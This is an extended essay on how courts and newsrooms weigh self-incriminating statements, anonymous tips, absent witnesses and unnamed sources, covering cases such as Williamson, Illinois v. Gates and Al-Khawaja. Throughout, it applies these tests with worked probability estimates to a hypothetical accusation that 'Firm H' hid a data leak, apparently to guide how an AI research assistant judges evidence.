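*Williamson* began when a deputy sheriff stopped a rental car for weaving and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases. The driver, Reginald Harris, told a federal drug agent by telephone that he had got the cocaine from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, that it belonged to Fredel Williamson, and that he was supposed to leave it in a particular dumpster that night. He repeated this in person a few hours later. But when the agent prepared to have the drugs delivered under surveillance, Harris said the story wasn't true.

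In his second version, Harris said he was taking the cocaine to Atlanta for Williamson, who had been driving ahead of him in another rental car. He said a staged delivery was pointless because Williamson had turned round and driven past while the police had the trunk open. Harris said he had lied because he was afraid of Williamson. He refused to let the agent record him and wouldn't sign a written statement. The agent promised to tell the prosecutor about any cooperation but offered no reward.

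Other evidence pointed to Williamson. The luggage bore his sister's initials, the rental agreement listed him as a driver, and the glove compartment held an envelope addressed to him. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, even after the prosecution gave him immunity and the judge held him in contempt. The judge therefore let the agent tell the jury everything Harris had said, reasoning that it was a confession and so against Harris's interest. The jury convicted Williamson.

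All nine Supreme Court justices voted to set aside the appeal court's decision upholding the conviction, though they disagreed about why. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, held that a judge must consider each remark in a confession separately. Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine was clearly against his interest, because ignorance was his only possible defence. His remarks about Williamson did little to increase his own liability and might have reduced it, since minor participants who help to catch the leader often get shorter sentences. Making those remarks alongside the admission did not make them more credible. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," O'Connor wrote, and the details in Harris's first story that didn't incriminate him had turned out to be false.

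Legal scholars had argued for decades over how much of a statement to accept when only part of it is against the speaker's interest. In *Williamson*, Justice Anthony Kennedy described the three main positions. John Henry Wigmore would have accepted every fact in the statement, because he thought the speaker was in a truthful frame of mind. Charles McCormick would have kept neutral remarks, such as "John and" in "John and I robbed the bank", but was doubtful about self-serving ones, such as "John, not I, shot the bank teller". Bernard Jefferson would have accepted only the damaging fact itself, and the Court came close to his view.

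Kennedy preferred McCormick's position and warned that the Court's rule could hurt innocent defendants. If an absent man had said "I robbed the store alone", a person on trial for the robbery could tell the jury only that the man had said "I robbed the store", without the word that mattered most to the defendant. O'Connor and Justice Antonin Scalia answered that context decides whether a remark is damaging. "Sam and I went to Joe's house" sounds harmless, but it incriminates the speaker if Sam and Joe are known conspirators.

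Four justices, led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with enough cocaine for a minimum sentence of 12 years, so denying knowledge would hardly have helped him. By admitting what the police could already prove, he risked little and gained a chance to present Williamson as the main culprit. Ginsburg's argument seems right about Harris, and it depends on how much he still had to lose, which a court can't tell from the wording of a confession.

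The same split applies to the Firm H email. The manager's admission does not support the claim that the chief executive ordered the deletion, so the two remarks can keep their likelihood ratios from the previous section, 50 for the admission and 1.5 for the claim. Context could change the second ratio. If the manager had written that the chief executive ordered the deletion "before the regulator arrives", the remark would also show that the manager knew the purpose was to hide evidence, which would make the manager's position worse.

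By Ginsburg's argument, the date of the email also matters. If the manager wrote it before anyone had noticed the missing logs, the admission put the manager at risk. If an auditor had already found the manager's account in the deletion records, the manager was admitting something undeniable, and an assistant should be more suspicious of the email's other claims.

### Evidence that might clear a defendant

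A rule against unreliable statements can also keep out evidence of innocence. In *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction partly because the trial judge had applied the hearsay rule too rigidly. Somebody in a crowd in Woodville, Mississippi, had shot a policeman, Aaron Liberty. Before he died, Liberty fired back and hit Leon Chambers, whom the state charged with the murder. But another man, Gable McDonald, told three friends on separate occasions that he had shot Liberty, and later swore to it in writing. A month after that he withdrew the confession, saying that a Reverend Stokes had promised him he wouldn't go to jail and would share in the proceeds of a lawsuit against the town.

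The jury heard McDonald's written confession and his retraction, but the judge excluded his friends' testimony that he had also confessed to them, because Mississippi admitted hearsay statements against a person's financial interest but not confessions of crime. Chambers also couldn't cross-examine McDonald, because Chambers had called him as a witness and an old state rule stopped a party from challenging its own witness.

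The Supreme Court found four reasons to trust what McDonald had told his friends. He had spoken spontaneously, to people close to him, soon after the shooting. Other evidence supported his account, including an eyewitness and proof that he had owned a revolver of the right calibre. He had nothing to gain from telling them and risked prosecution. He was also in the courtroom, so the state could have questioned him. The Court concluded that judges must not apply the hearsay rule "mechanistically to defeat the ends of justice".

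The Court said that the sheer number of independent confessions corroborated each one. Three friends' testimony is good evidence that McDonald confessed, but it is weaker evidence that the confession was true, because he could have made the same false boast to all three. The eyewitness and the revolver were better support because neither depended on McDonald's honesty.

*Lozado* had the opposite outcome. Denver police found ten bullets in Gregory Lozado's car, and prosecutors charged him with possessing ammunition as a convicted felon. Months later his brother-in-law, Novelle Farris, told federal agents that the bullets were his own. Because Farris used illegal drugs, federal law barred him from having ammunition, so he had in fact confessed to a crime. The trial judge still excluded his statement, the jury convicted Lozado, and he received a 235-month sentence.

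The Tenth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that a reasonable person in Farris's position wouldn't have known about this law. Even Lozado's lawyer hadn't heard of it until the case. The agents had also assured Farris that they wouldn't arrest him. A damaging statement is more believable only if the speaker knows it is damaging, so judges should use any evidence of what the speaker actually knew. Without such evidence, they have to ask what a reasonable person would have known.

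Nothing corroborated Farris's claim either. He said there were 40 to 50 bullets in the car, described them wrongly, and had a family reason to help Lozado, who had already told the police that the bullets were his own. But the trial judge did accept another admission from the same interview, that drugs in a pair of shorts at Lozado's apartment belonged to Farris. Anyone would know that was risky to say, and the shorts contained Farris's payslips.

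Farris's statement about the bullets was weak evidence. Jurors would probably have noticed the mistakes, which is also a reason to let them hear it. By excluding the statement, the judge treated weak evidence as worthless, as a rule that can only admit or exclude evidence will sometimes require.

For the Firm H email, *Lozado* raises the question of what the manager knew. A manager who thought deleting old logs was routine would not have seen any harm in mentioning it. The admission is much stronger evidence if the manager had received a notice to preserve the logs.

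### People who damage themselves falsely

The exception assumes that people seldom tell lies that hurt them. O'Connor called this a "common sense notion" but did not measure how often it fails. The Tenth Circuit quotes a treatise's warning that "liars, crackpots and publicity seekers" will confess to things they never did. Others confess to protect somebody they love or fear. In a 1911 case that the Supreme Court discusses in *Chambers*, a man had supposedly confessed to a murder his brother was charged with. The Mississippi court suspected that he wanted to free his brother, and since he had fled, he might have known that he would never be punished.

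Mississippi's lawyers imagined a more elaborate scheme. Suppose the state charges A with a crime. B tells two friends that he did it, then disappears. The friends truthfully repeat B's words at A's trial, and the jury acquits A. B comes back with an alibi, A says he was guilty after all, and another jury acquits B. The state can't try A again, and nobody has lied under oath. The Supreme Court replied that the scheme works only if B is absent from A's trial, whereas McDonald was in court to answer questions.

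Courts have mostly answered this criticism by requiring corroboration, though only in criminal cases. They also examine statements from relatives and close friends more strictly, and they have excluded some confessions that followed an explicit promise of leniency. These precautions are sensible, but by adopting them courts accept much of the critics' argument. If judges must check whether the speaker had some other motive and whether other evidence supports the statement, damage to the speaker is only one of several signs that the statement is true.

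A statement can damage one of the speaker's interests while serving another. A junior engineer who claims to have helped hide the leak at Firm H risks a lawsuit, but might win admiration online as a whistleblower. An assistant should ask whether the speaker believed, when making the statement, that it would hurt them overall. Anonymous posters usually don't believe this, because nobody can sue or fire a person they can't identify.

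Suspects sometimes confess falsely because of police pressure. Rule 804(b)(3) does not protect them when prosecutors use their confessions at their own trials, because courts admit those confessions under a different rule. The main safeguard is the constitutional ban on involuntary confessions.

### A party's own words, and its silence

That different route is Rule 801(d)(2) in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), which lets each side use the other side's own statements as evidence without showing that they are reliable or were against interest when made. The rule also covers what employees say about their work while they hold the job, so a customer suing Firm H could offer the security manager's whole email against the firm, including the remark about the chief executive. At a criminal trial of the chief executive, the prosecutor would probably have to rely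 on Rule 804(b)(3) and might be unable to use that remark.

The reason is fairness between opponents. Firm H can't reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and it can call its own witnesses to explain what its employees wrote. But the firm can't use its own statements in the same way to help its case. To prove that there was no leak, its lawyers couldn't simply offer the spokesperson's denial. They would have to call a witness who knew about the servers and could answer questions in court.

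An assistant that reads about the lawsuit should therefore not report that a judge "accepted" the email as though the judge had found it reliable. It also shouldn't copy the rule, because whom the customer is suing doesn't affect whether the chief executive gave the order.

A party can also adopt somebody else's statement by staying silent. If an engineer said to the chief executive at a meeting, "You had us wipe the logs," and the chief executive said nothing, a court might treat the silence as agreement. It can do so only if the chief executive heard and understood the accusation and was free to answer, and if an innocent person would have objected in that situation. US courts are more cautious in criminal cases because suspects often keep quiet on a lawyer's advice. Prosecutors generally can't use a suspect's silence after police have warned them of their right to silence.

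These conditions rarely hold online, where a company may never see a forum post. An assistant shouldn't treat the company's silence as agreement unless it can tell that the company knew about the accusation and was answering others like it.

In May 2025 Furman's committee was holding in reserve a draft rule about evidence fabricated with AI. Under the draft, a party that calls an item a deepfake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is one. If it does, the other side must show that the item is more likely than not authentic. If Firm H merely called the manager's email a forgery, the court wouldn't investigate. If the firm produced mail records showing that no such message left the manager's account, the customer would have to prove that the email was real. Like the calculations in the previous section, the draft gives much more weight to a specific denial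 than to a bare one, which has almost no effect.

### The English approach to civil cases

In England and Wales, a court hearing a civil case can't exclude evidence just because it is hearsay. The judge admits it and decides how much weight to give it. Section 4 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* requires the judge to consider any circumstances that reasonably bear on the evidence's reliability, and lists six in particular.

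| Circumstance in section 4 | Example from Firm H |
|---|---|
| Whether the party could reasonably have brought the speaker to court | A customer who relies on the manager's email needs a good reason for not calling the manager |
| Whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events | A post from the week of the deletion counts for more than one from two years later |
| Whether the evidence involves several layers of hearsay | If the poster heard about the leak from a colleague, the news sites have it at third hand |
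| Whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent | The poster may have a grudge, the spokesperson has an employer, and the competitor wants customers |
| Whether the statement was edited, made jointly or made for a particular purpose | Managers and lawyers may have drafted the denial together to protect the firm |
| Whether the use of hearsay suggests an attempt to prevent proper evaluation | Firm H offers an engineer's written account and keeps the engineer away from questions |

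A motive to misrepresent lowers the weight of a statement but doesn't disqualify it. Courts consider the motives of "any person involved", including people who only passed the statement on. *Law Sheet No.4 Hearsay Evidence* (2014), the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for coroners, the officials who investigate unexplained deaths, recommends these provisions to help them judge hearsay. Under this guidance, a document by an unknown author may deserve considerable weight in the circumstances, while other evidence may be "so tinged with false motives" that it would be dangerous to rely on it much.

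The English approach suits an AI research assistant better than the American one. US judges exclude statements largely to protect jurors who might overvalue them, so the judge has to read a statement that the jurors never see. An assistant fills both roles, so it would have read the spokesperson's denial before it could rule it inadmissible. It is more like an English civil judge, who usually sits without a jury and has to give every statement some weight, even if that weight is close to zero. It also doesn't need to discard weak evidence such as Farris's statement, which might matter when combined with other evidence.

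Still, one serious argument for exclusion is that people find it hard to ignore what they have heard. The prosecutor in *Williamson* told the trial judge that if it had been wrong to admit Harris's remarks, the only solution was a new trial, because nobody could remove them from the jurors' minds. If a language model is similarly swayed by claims it has been told to discount, keeping those claims out of its context would be safer than asking it to weigh them. English judges also see only the evidence that a few parties have bothered to present, whereas anyone can put a hundred copies of an accusation on the web. Filtering out obvious spam before the model reads it is a reasonable form of exclusion. Excluding the email or the denial is much harder to justify, because a user who asks about Firm H needs to know that both exist.

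Section 4 doesn't specify how much any circumstance should count, so a judge could go through all six and still believe whomever they favored at the start. The American cases add some of the missing constraints. *Williamson* requires the reader to split a statement into separate remarks before weighing any of them, and *Lozado* requires evidence, or at least a reasonable assumption, that the speaker knew a remark would be harmful. An assistant can apply both requirements using only the text and some facts about the speaker.

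An AI research assistant can't cross-examine anyone, but it can look for records of someone else doing so. Trial transcripts, sworn interviews before trial and parliamentary hearings often record an interested person answering hostile questions. If the security manager later testified and kept to the same account of the chief executive's order under cross-examination, the transcript would deserve more weight than the email, even though the manager still had an interest in shifting the blame.

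## When does the law rely on an anonymous accusation?

Courts rarely accept an anonymous accusation as proof of guilt, but they sometimes let police act on one. At trial, the forum post about Firm H would normally be inadmissible hearsay. A similar tip to the police might still justify stopping a car or searching a house, because officers can then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the tipster's word.

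The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To search a home, police generally need a warrant based on *probable cause*, which the Supreme Court describes as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. To stop someone briefly, they need only *reasonable suspicion*, meaning specific, objective grounds for suspecting that person of a crime.

### A letter that predicted a journey

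On 3 May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an unsigned letter that accused a local couple, Sue and Lance Gates, of living off drug sales. According to the letter, Sue was driving to Florida that day and would leave the car there to be loaded, then fly home. Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back with more than $100,000 worth of drugs in the trunk. The letter also said there were drugs in the couple's basement.

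A detective found that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched Lance arrive and go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates. The next morning he and a woman drove north in a car with his licence plate. A judge then issued a warrant to search the car and the house, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the warrant, though it was inclined to agree that the letter alone would not have justified it. Nothing in the letter suggested that the writer was honest or explained how the writer knew about the drugs. Some courts had treated honesty and knowledge as separate tests that every tip must pass. The Court told judges to weigh them together, so that strong evidence of one could make up for weak evidence of the other. The writer probably got the letter's travel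 predictions from the couple or somebody they trusted, and a person who knew those plans might well know about the drugs too.

One prediction was wrong, since Sue drove home with Lance instead of flying back alone. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought this error mattered a great deal. Under the letter's plan, one of the couple would always have been at home, as if to guard something valuable, but in fact both were over a thousand miles away. And without Sue's odd round trip, the journey looked like a short holiday. The majority correctly answered that informants need not be infallible, but Stevens's argument was stronger, because the letter was wrong about the part of the journey that an innocent couple would be least likely to make.

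### Public details and inside knowledge

In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told police in Montgomery that Vanessa White would leave an apartment building at a particular time, get into a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight, and drive to Dobey's Motel with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers found the car, saw White get in empty-handed, followed her for four miles along the most direct route to the motel, and stopped her just short of it. With her permission, they searched the car and found marijuana in an attaché case. They later found three milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

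The U.S. Supreme Court gave almost no weight to the caller's accurate description of the car, which anybody could have seen in the parking lot. It gave more to the prediction of White's movements, because few people know where somebody is about to go. The Court called the case close but upheld the stop. Stevens dissented again, writing that neighbours often know when a person leaves and where she is going without knowing what is in her briefcase, and that White might have worked at the motel. Anyone who knew her well enough to hold a grudge could have made the same prediction.

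The Court refused to go further in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An unknown caller had told Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three black men there, one of them in a plaid shirt. They saw no gun and nothing suspicious, but they frisked the one in the plaid shirt, a 15-year-old, and found a gun in his pocket.

All nine justices in *Florida v. J.L.* held the search unlawful. Ginsburg (2000) explained that an accurate description of someone's clothes and location helps police find the person the caller means, but doesn't show that the caller knows about a hidden crime. A tip has to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality". The gun couldn't justify the search, because the officers found it only by searching J.L.

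C. Peter Erlinder, a law professor writing soon after this decision, went further and argued that correct predictions of lawful behaviour reveal virtually nothing about an alleged crime. The earlier figures for the Firm H post suggest that this is too strong. The post's author might be a knowledgeable engineer, a former employee with a grudge or an outsider. Suppose the post gives a server's internal name, which Firm H has never published, and a later court filing confirms it. The engineer might include this name half the time, the former employee 5% of the time and the outsider never. A post with the right name would then appear 10.8% of the time if the firm hid a leak and 0.8% of the time if it did not. This likelihood ratio of 13.5 raises the probability of a hidden leak from 20% to about 77%. Without the name, the post raised it to only 43%.

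If the post had instead named the chief executive, whom anyone can look up, all three authors could have included the name equally easily, and the probability would stay at 43%. A confirmed detail helps by making it more likely that the author had access to the facts, and how much it helps depends on who else could have known it.

Someone with access can still lie, as Stevens pointed out. The calculation assumes that an engineer with real knowledge would post a false accusation only 1% of the time. If resentment raised that to 5%, the probability of a hidden leak would be about 49% after the same server name was confirmed.

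### Callers who might face punishment

Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result in *J.L.* but added that some unnamed informants deserve more trust than others. He wrote that a truly anonymous caller "can lie with impunity", whereas somebody who stops a car beside an officer to report a crime face to face is taking a risk. He also thought that a caller with a recognisable voice who had been right on two previous nights deserved some trust on the third. A forum account with a long record of accurate posts could likewise earn trust without its owner being named.

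Whether police could trace the caller became important in *Navarette v. California* (2014). In August 2008 a 911 caller reported that a silver Ford pickup had run her off a California highway, and gave its licence plate number. About 18 minutes after the call, an officer passed the truck 19 miles further south. He turned round, followed it for about five minutes, and stopped it on suspicion of drunk driving. Officers smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds of it in the truck.

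Justice Clarence Thomas (2014), writing for a five-justice majority, upheld the stop. The caller said she had experienced the event herself, and she apparently called within minutes, which left little time to invent a story. Emergency calls can also be recorded and traced, and California punishes false reports, so a liar would "think twice before using such a system". Thomas conceded that this too was a close case.

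Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent joined by three colleagues in *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014), argued that confirming the truck's colour, plate and direction did nothing to show that it had run anyone off the road, because everybody who saw the truck knew those details. The caller's claim to be an eyewitness proved nothing either, he argued, because a liar would claim the same. The caller also had time to stop, note the number and make up a story. Scalia agreed with a brief by defence lawyers that what matters is whether callers believe they are anonymous, even if the police could trace them.

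Scalia objected most strongly to inferring drunkenness from one bad manoeuvre. The driver might have swerved to avoid an animal, or been arguing about sport. Scalia put the share of careless or reckless traffic violations committed by drunk drivers at 0.1%, which he said was a guess. The officers had then watched the truck for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, which he thought counted against the tip. Thomas replied that a drunk driver may drive more carefully when a police car is behind him.

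Scalia's criticism of the confirmed details seems correct and follows directly from *J.L.* He was less convincing on the caller's account of how she knew, because a direct report of an experience at least rules out an honest person repeating a rumour, though it can still be a lie. His point about whether a caller believes she is anonymous is the most useful for judging online posts, since a forum may keep records that could identify a user who feels safe.

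The caller in *Prado Navarette v. California* had given her name. According to a footnote by Justice Thomas, the defence didn't dispute that she identified herself on the recording, but the prosecution never introduced it because neither she nor the dispatcher who took the call came to the hearing. The courts then treated her as anonymous. An AI research assistant can make the same mistake if the page it reads leaves out a source's name that the original report gave.

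Police found drugs or a gun in all four cases, which makes anonymous tips look more accurate than they may be. When police stop someone because of a false tip, that person usually drives away and has no criminal case in which to challenge the stop. Kennedy noted in *J.L.* that Florida had supplied no data on how often such tips are true.

### Why a stop needs less evidence than a conviction

In *White* the Court said that reasonable suspicion can rest on less evidence than probable cause, and on less reliable evidence. Both standards are well below proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a conviction requires. An innocent driver loses some minutes and some dignity in a mistaken stop, a much smaller harm than the years in prison that can follow a mistaken conviction. A stop can also produce new evidence that corrects the mistake.

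How likely an accusation must be to justify acting on it depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If letting a drunk driver continue is 19 times as bad as stopping a sober one, stopping the driver makes sense when the chance of drunkenness is above 5%. If convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a conviction makes sense only when the chance of guilt is above 95%. Courts don't calculate like this, and the majority in *Gates* doubted that a precise number for probable cause would help. But Scalia came close in his dissent when he said the Court needed grounds to believe that at least 1 in 10 or 1 in 20 such violations involved a drunk driver.

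Scalia accepted that the tip in *Navarette* was reason enough to follow and watch the truck, but he thought it too weak to justify forcing the driver to stop.

### Anonymous and absent witnesses in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights gives defendants the right to examine the witnesses against them. The European Court of Human Rights has had to decide how far a conviction can rest on statements from people the defence never questioned. An *anonymous witness* is one whose identity the defence doesn't know. An *absent witness* is one who doesn't come to the trial, though the defence may know their name.

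In 1982 a Dutch court sentenced Slobodan Kostovski to six years in prison for an armed bank robbery. Case records on the legal database Lexploria describe the decisive evidence as statements by two people who wanted to remain anonymous because they feared reprisals. The police had heard both, but an investigating judge had heard only one. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair. As the case summary *Kostovski v The Netherlands* explains, Kostovski needed to know who the witnesses were to show that they were unreliable. He couldn't have found out, for example, if one of them was a rival with a grudge.

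Anonymity doesn't always make a trial unfair. The summary *Kok v The Netherlands* describes a 1999 decision about an informant who told police about a weapons delivery. An investigating judge saw the informant in person and confirmed that the fear of reprisals was well founded. Defence lawyers in another room asked questions and heard the answers through a voice-distorting link. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this procedure, although the judge withheld the exact date of the delivery, which made it harder for the defendant to prove an alibi.

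*Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned two absent witnesses, one who had killed herself before the trial and one who was too frightened to attend. A later opinion at the European Court of Human Rights sets out the three questions that judges took from it:

- whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence
- whether the statement was the "sole or decisive" evidence against the defendant
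- if it was, whether there were enough "counterbalancing factors", such as supporting evidence and strong procedural safeguards.

The court found no breach in the case of the dead woman, whose account other witnesses had supported, but it found one in the case of the frightened witness.

A decisive statement therefore doesn't automatically make a trial unfair. *These days in Strasbourg* (2013) reports a Polish case in which the sole and decisive evidence came from a co-suspect who had killed himself before the trial. The court still found enough counterbalancing factors. The result is troubling because a co-suspect has an obvious reason to shift blame, and nobody could question this one at the trial.

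Judges also disagree about how far safeguards can make up for the defence's inability to question a witness. A German court had sentenced a man named Schatschaschwili to nine and a half years for two robberies, and the only eyewitnesses to one of them didn't attend his trial. A separate opinion at the European Court of Human Rights points out that he could never ask why they had failed to identify him from photographs. The court's *Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2014) found no breach, but a larger panel found one in *Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015). The larger panel accepted that the witnesses had a good reason to stay away, but objected that the authorities had let them leave the country without first giving a defence lawyer the chance to question them. Six dissenting judges thought the other safeguards were enough.

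### What the forum post justifies

The Firm H post does poorly on the American tests. The poster claims to be a former engineer but offers nothing that only an engineer would know, and probably feels safe from punishment. If the post had mentioned the deleted logs before the security manager's email became public, it would resemble the *Gates* letter, because it would include a confirmed detail that few people could have known. Even then, the poster could know about the deletion without knowing about a leak, just as a tipster could know White's destination without knowing what she carried.

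The post still justifies looking further. An assistant can search for notices to regulators, stolen customer records or former staff who speak under their own names. These searches take a little time and, unlike a traffic stop, don't affect the accused, so an assistant needs even less evidence to begin them than a police officer needs to stop a car.

Stating that Firm H hid a leak is closer to a conviction, because it can damage the firm and the user may treat the matter as settled. To apply the European test, the assistant can set aside the post, along with the news sites and the competitor's blog that only repeat it, and see what remains. That leaves the manager's email, in which the manager admits to deleting logs but doesn't mention a leak, so the post is decisive. Its author is anonymous and absent, which puts the firm in a worse position than Kok, whose lawyers could at least put questions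 to the witness. The spokesperson can deny the accusation but can't show that its author has a grudge or never worked there.

If Firm H later confesses, the assistant should believe there was a leak. But the confession wouldn't justify an earlier answer that presented the post as fact, just as finding the gun in J.L.'s pocket didn't justify the search.

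## How do news organisations handle anonymous sources and denials?

Newspapers publish accusations from unnamed people that a court would not let a jury hear. Before they do, a reporter normally learns who the source is, an editor decides whether to rely on that person, and someone asks the accused to respond. An AI research assistant sees only the finished article, so it has to work out from the wording which of these steps the newspaper took.

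### When editors agree to withhold a name

The Associated Press (2024) sets three conditions for using material from an anonymous source. First, the material must be information, not opinion or speculation, and vital to the report. Second, the source must be unwilling to provide it without anonymity, and the agency must have no other way to get it. Third, the source must be reliable and "in a position to have direct knowledge of the information". The policy the Associated Press described in 2005 was looser, requiring only that the source be in a position to have accurate information. It might have allowed a source who heard about a leak from a colleague, which the current policy rules out.

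A news manager must learn the source's identity, vet the material and approve it before the story goes to the editing desk. The story must include the source's reason for wanting anonymity, as full a description of the source as possible and, if relevant, the source's motive. A former engineer who had seen the leak at Firm H could meet these conditions, but the forum post could not, because the Associated Press bans quoting social media posts whose authors it can't identify.

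Reuters, another international agency, similarly tells reporters in its *Standards & Values* to weigh an unnamed source's "track record, position and motive". It allows a story to rely on one anonymous source only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation, when the source is trusted, has direct knowledge and provides credible information.

The New York Times calls anonymity "a last resort" in a memo published by Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, and requires top editors to approve it. The memo followed an error, described in iMediaEthics' *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect 'Integrity'*, in which the Times relied on an anonymous source and wrongly reported that one of the San Bernardino attackers had posted openly on social media about jihad. An older memo, in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources*, suggests asking about a source's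 stake, such as whether the source was fired by the company or opposes the bill in question. It also says that at least one editor must know who the source is.

The 2014 *SPJ Code of Ethics*, a voluntary code from the US Society of Professional Journalists, tells journalists to consider a source's motives before promising anonymity and says the public needs enough information to judge those motives. Members approved a new version in October 2026 with 93% of the vote, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The changes address source transparency and fairness in reporting allegations, among other subjects.

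Newsrooms haven't always treated anonymity as a last resort. Artspeak's *Daniel Okrent’s 2004 New York Times Column Even More Relevant Today* reproduces a count from December 2003 in which 40% of the Times articles examined used at least one anonymous source, and the average day's paper contained 36 such sources. Banning them altogether is hard for a paper that covers governments. According to the American Journalism Review, Washington Post editor Ben Bradlee once tried it and gave up after two days.

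Smaller newspapers find it easier to ban anonymous sources. In a 2005 survey by the Associated Press and an association of editors, 103 of 419 newspapers said they never let their reporters quote anonymous sources. Only 28% of US dailies replied, so the true proportion may differ. One editor with such a ban still printed news agency stories that used unnamed sources, because "sometimes you can't get anything out of Washington without them".

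### Competitors and people with grudges

Most newsroom rules cover motive in general, but the San Francisco Chronicle's *Anonymous Sources Policy* (2019) specifically mentions competitors. A section editor or somebody more senior must approve any opinion an unnamed source gives about an individual, especially if the source is a business or professional competitor. The paper sets a higher standard for derogatory comments about a person or an institution. They must help readers understand a crucial issue, and named sources, documents or public records should support them. The paper makes an exception for a source widely regarded as absolutely credible.

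Under this policy, if a competitor privately told a Chronicle reporter that Firm H had hidden a leak, the reporter would normally need a document or a named witness before printing the accusation. The competitor's remark would serve mainly as a tip, which seems appropriate.

Journalists may be tempted to print competitors' opinions because they are often lively. Poynter (2004) quotes unnamed rivals of Fox News who mocked its coverage of the Republican convention, one calling the network the party's "in-house organ". Alongside these remarks, Poynter cites the Washington Post's rule against personal attacks by unnamed sources. Damaging claims can also appear in a story as minor details. Nieman Reports describes a Philadelphia Inquirer article about why films reached the city late, in which an anonymous source alleged that a cinema operator paid its bills late. The article's main explanation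 didn't depend on that claim.

The usual example given against rejecting sources with bad motives is Mark Felt, the FBI's second in command in 1972. He secretly helped Bob Woodward of the Washington Post investigate the burglary of the Democratic Party's Watergate offices and the White House's attempts to hide its role. Felt had hoped to become director, but President Nixon had chosen an outsider a few weeks before the burglary. Felt also believed that the White House was obstructing the bureau's investigation. So he had both a grudge and a concern for the public interest, and nobody can say how much each mattered.

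Phil Lucas, who edited a Florida newspaper, told the 2005 survey that his paper would not have used Felt. He wanted to understand "exactly what ax the source is grinding" before quoting anyone anonymously. That rule would have kept largely accurate information from readers. Felt's resentment gave him a reason to tell the truth as well as to lie. He often confirmed information that Woodward and his colleague Carl Bernstein already had from elsewhere, or steered how they pursued it, so if he had lied, they would have had a good chance of noticing a conflict with their other evidence.

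Felt wouldn't have met today's rule about identity either. Bradlee knew that Woodward's source held a senior position, but learned his name only after Nixon resigned. Felt also denied being the source for about 30 years, including in his 1979 memoir. He gave mostly reliable information anonymously but false denials under his own name, because the risks of telling the truth were so different. His case doesn't show that resentful officials are usually right, because journalists remember him for a story that held up, and nobody has a list of the tips from resentful officials that didn't.

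### Unnamed to the reader, or unknown to everyone

A reporter almost always knows who an anonymous source is, and at large newspapers an editor usually does too. *A quick lesson on anonymous source usage* (Sullivan, 2017) explains that many readers think the newspaper doesn't know. Potter, in *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink*, therefore prefers the term "confidential source". For an assistant, the most important difference between a newspaper's unnamed source and the forum poster is that perhaps nobody can identify the poster.

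Identifying an anonymous source can make an accusation much stronger evidence. The Firm H post raised the probability of a hidden leak to 43% when its author was unknown. Suppose a reporter interviews the author and checks employment records before publishing. With these checks, the reporter always accepts an engineer who saw what happened but mistakenly accepts one in ten of the other possible authors. An accusation that passes has a likelihood ratio of about 11.5 instead of 3, which raises the probability to about 74%.

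This calculation assumes that the reporter made the checks. Daniel Okrent, then public editor of the New York Times, pointed out in 2004 that outsiders could not verify whether an editor knew each source's identity. Editors are required to know this partly because reporters can invent sources. The Society of Professional Journalists' *Anonymous Sources* cites Janet Cooke, who won a Pulitzer Prize for a Washington Post story about a child heroin addict that relied on sources she had made up.

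Occasionally even the newspaper doesn't know who its source is. In 2016 someone anonymously mailed the New York Times pages from Donald Trump's 1995 tax returns. Reporters took the pages to Jack Mitnick, the accountant who had prepared them. On one page, the first two digits of a loss of more than $900 million were out of line with the rest. Mitnick explained that his software couldn't print such a large loss, so he had added those digits with a typewriter. The Times could then publish without knowing the sender's name or motive, because the evidence no longer depended on the sender's honesty.

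An assistant can often tell from an article's wording whether a reporter dealt with the source directly. "A former engineer told the newspaper, on condition of anonymity" means that a reporter communicated with somebody and agreed not to name them. "An anonymous former engineer has claimed" might mean only that the writer read the claim on a forum. If the assistant shortens both to "an anonymous source said", the user can't tell whether anyone checked who was speaking.

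The Associated Press also requires its reporters to try to get information from another outlet's anonymous sources on the record, or at least to confirm it themselves. If the agency uses the material, it must credit the original outlet. An article that says only "according to another news site" therefore gives little reason to think its own reporter spoke to the source.

### What "a person familiar with the matter" reveals

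When a publication cites "a person familiar with the matter", it means that it thinks the source knows about the subject. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether the source attended a meeting, read a summary or heard about it from a friend, or which side the source is on. A person familiar with a dispute at Firm H could be an engineer, the chief executive's lawyer or a banker working for a competitor.

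An anonymous source in an article about a company could be its chief executive. The Associated Press tells reporters not to write that somebody declined to comment if they are already quoting that person anonymously. Doing so would be literally true but would make readers think the information came from somebody else. An assistant can't assume that every outlet follows this rule, so when an article says "the company declined to comment", the company's managers may still be the source of its other claims.

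A better description explains how the source knows the information. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* suggests "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing". A reader still doesn't know this person's motive, but can tell that the information came from documents and can look for the filing later.

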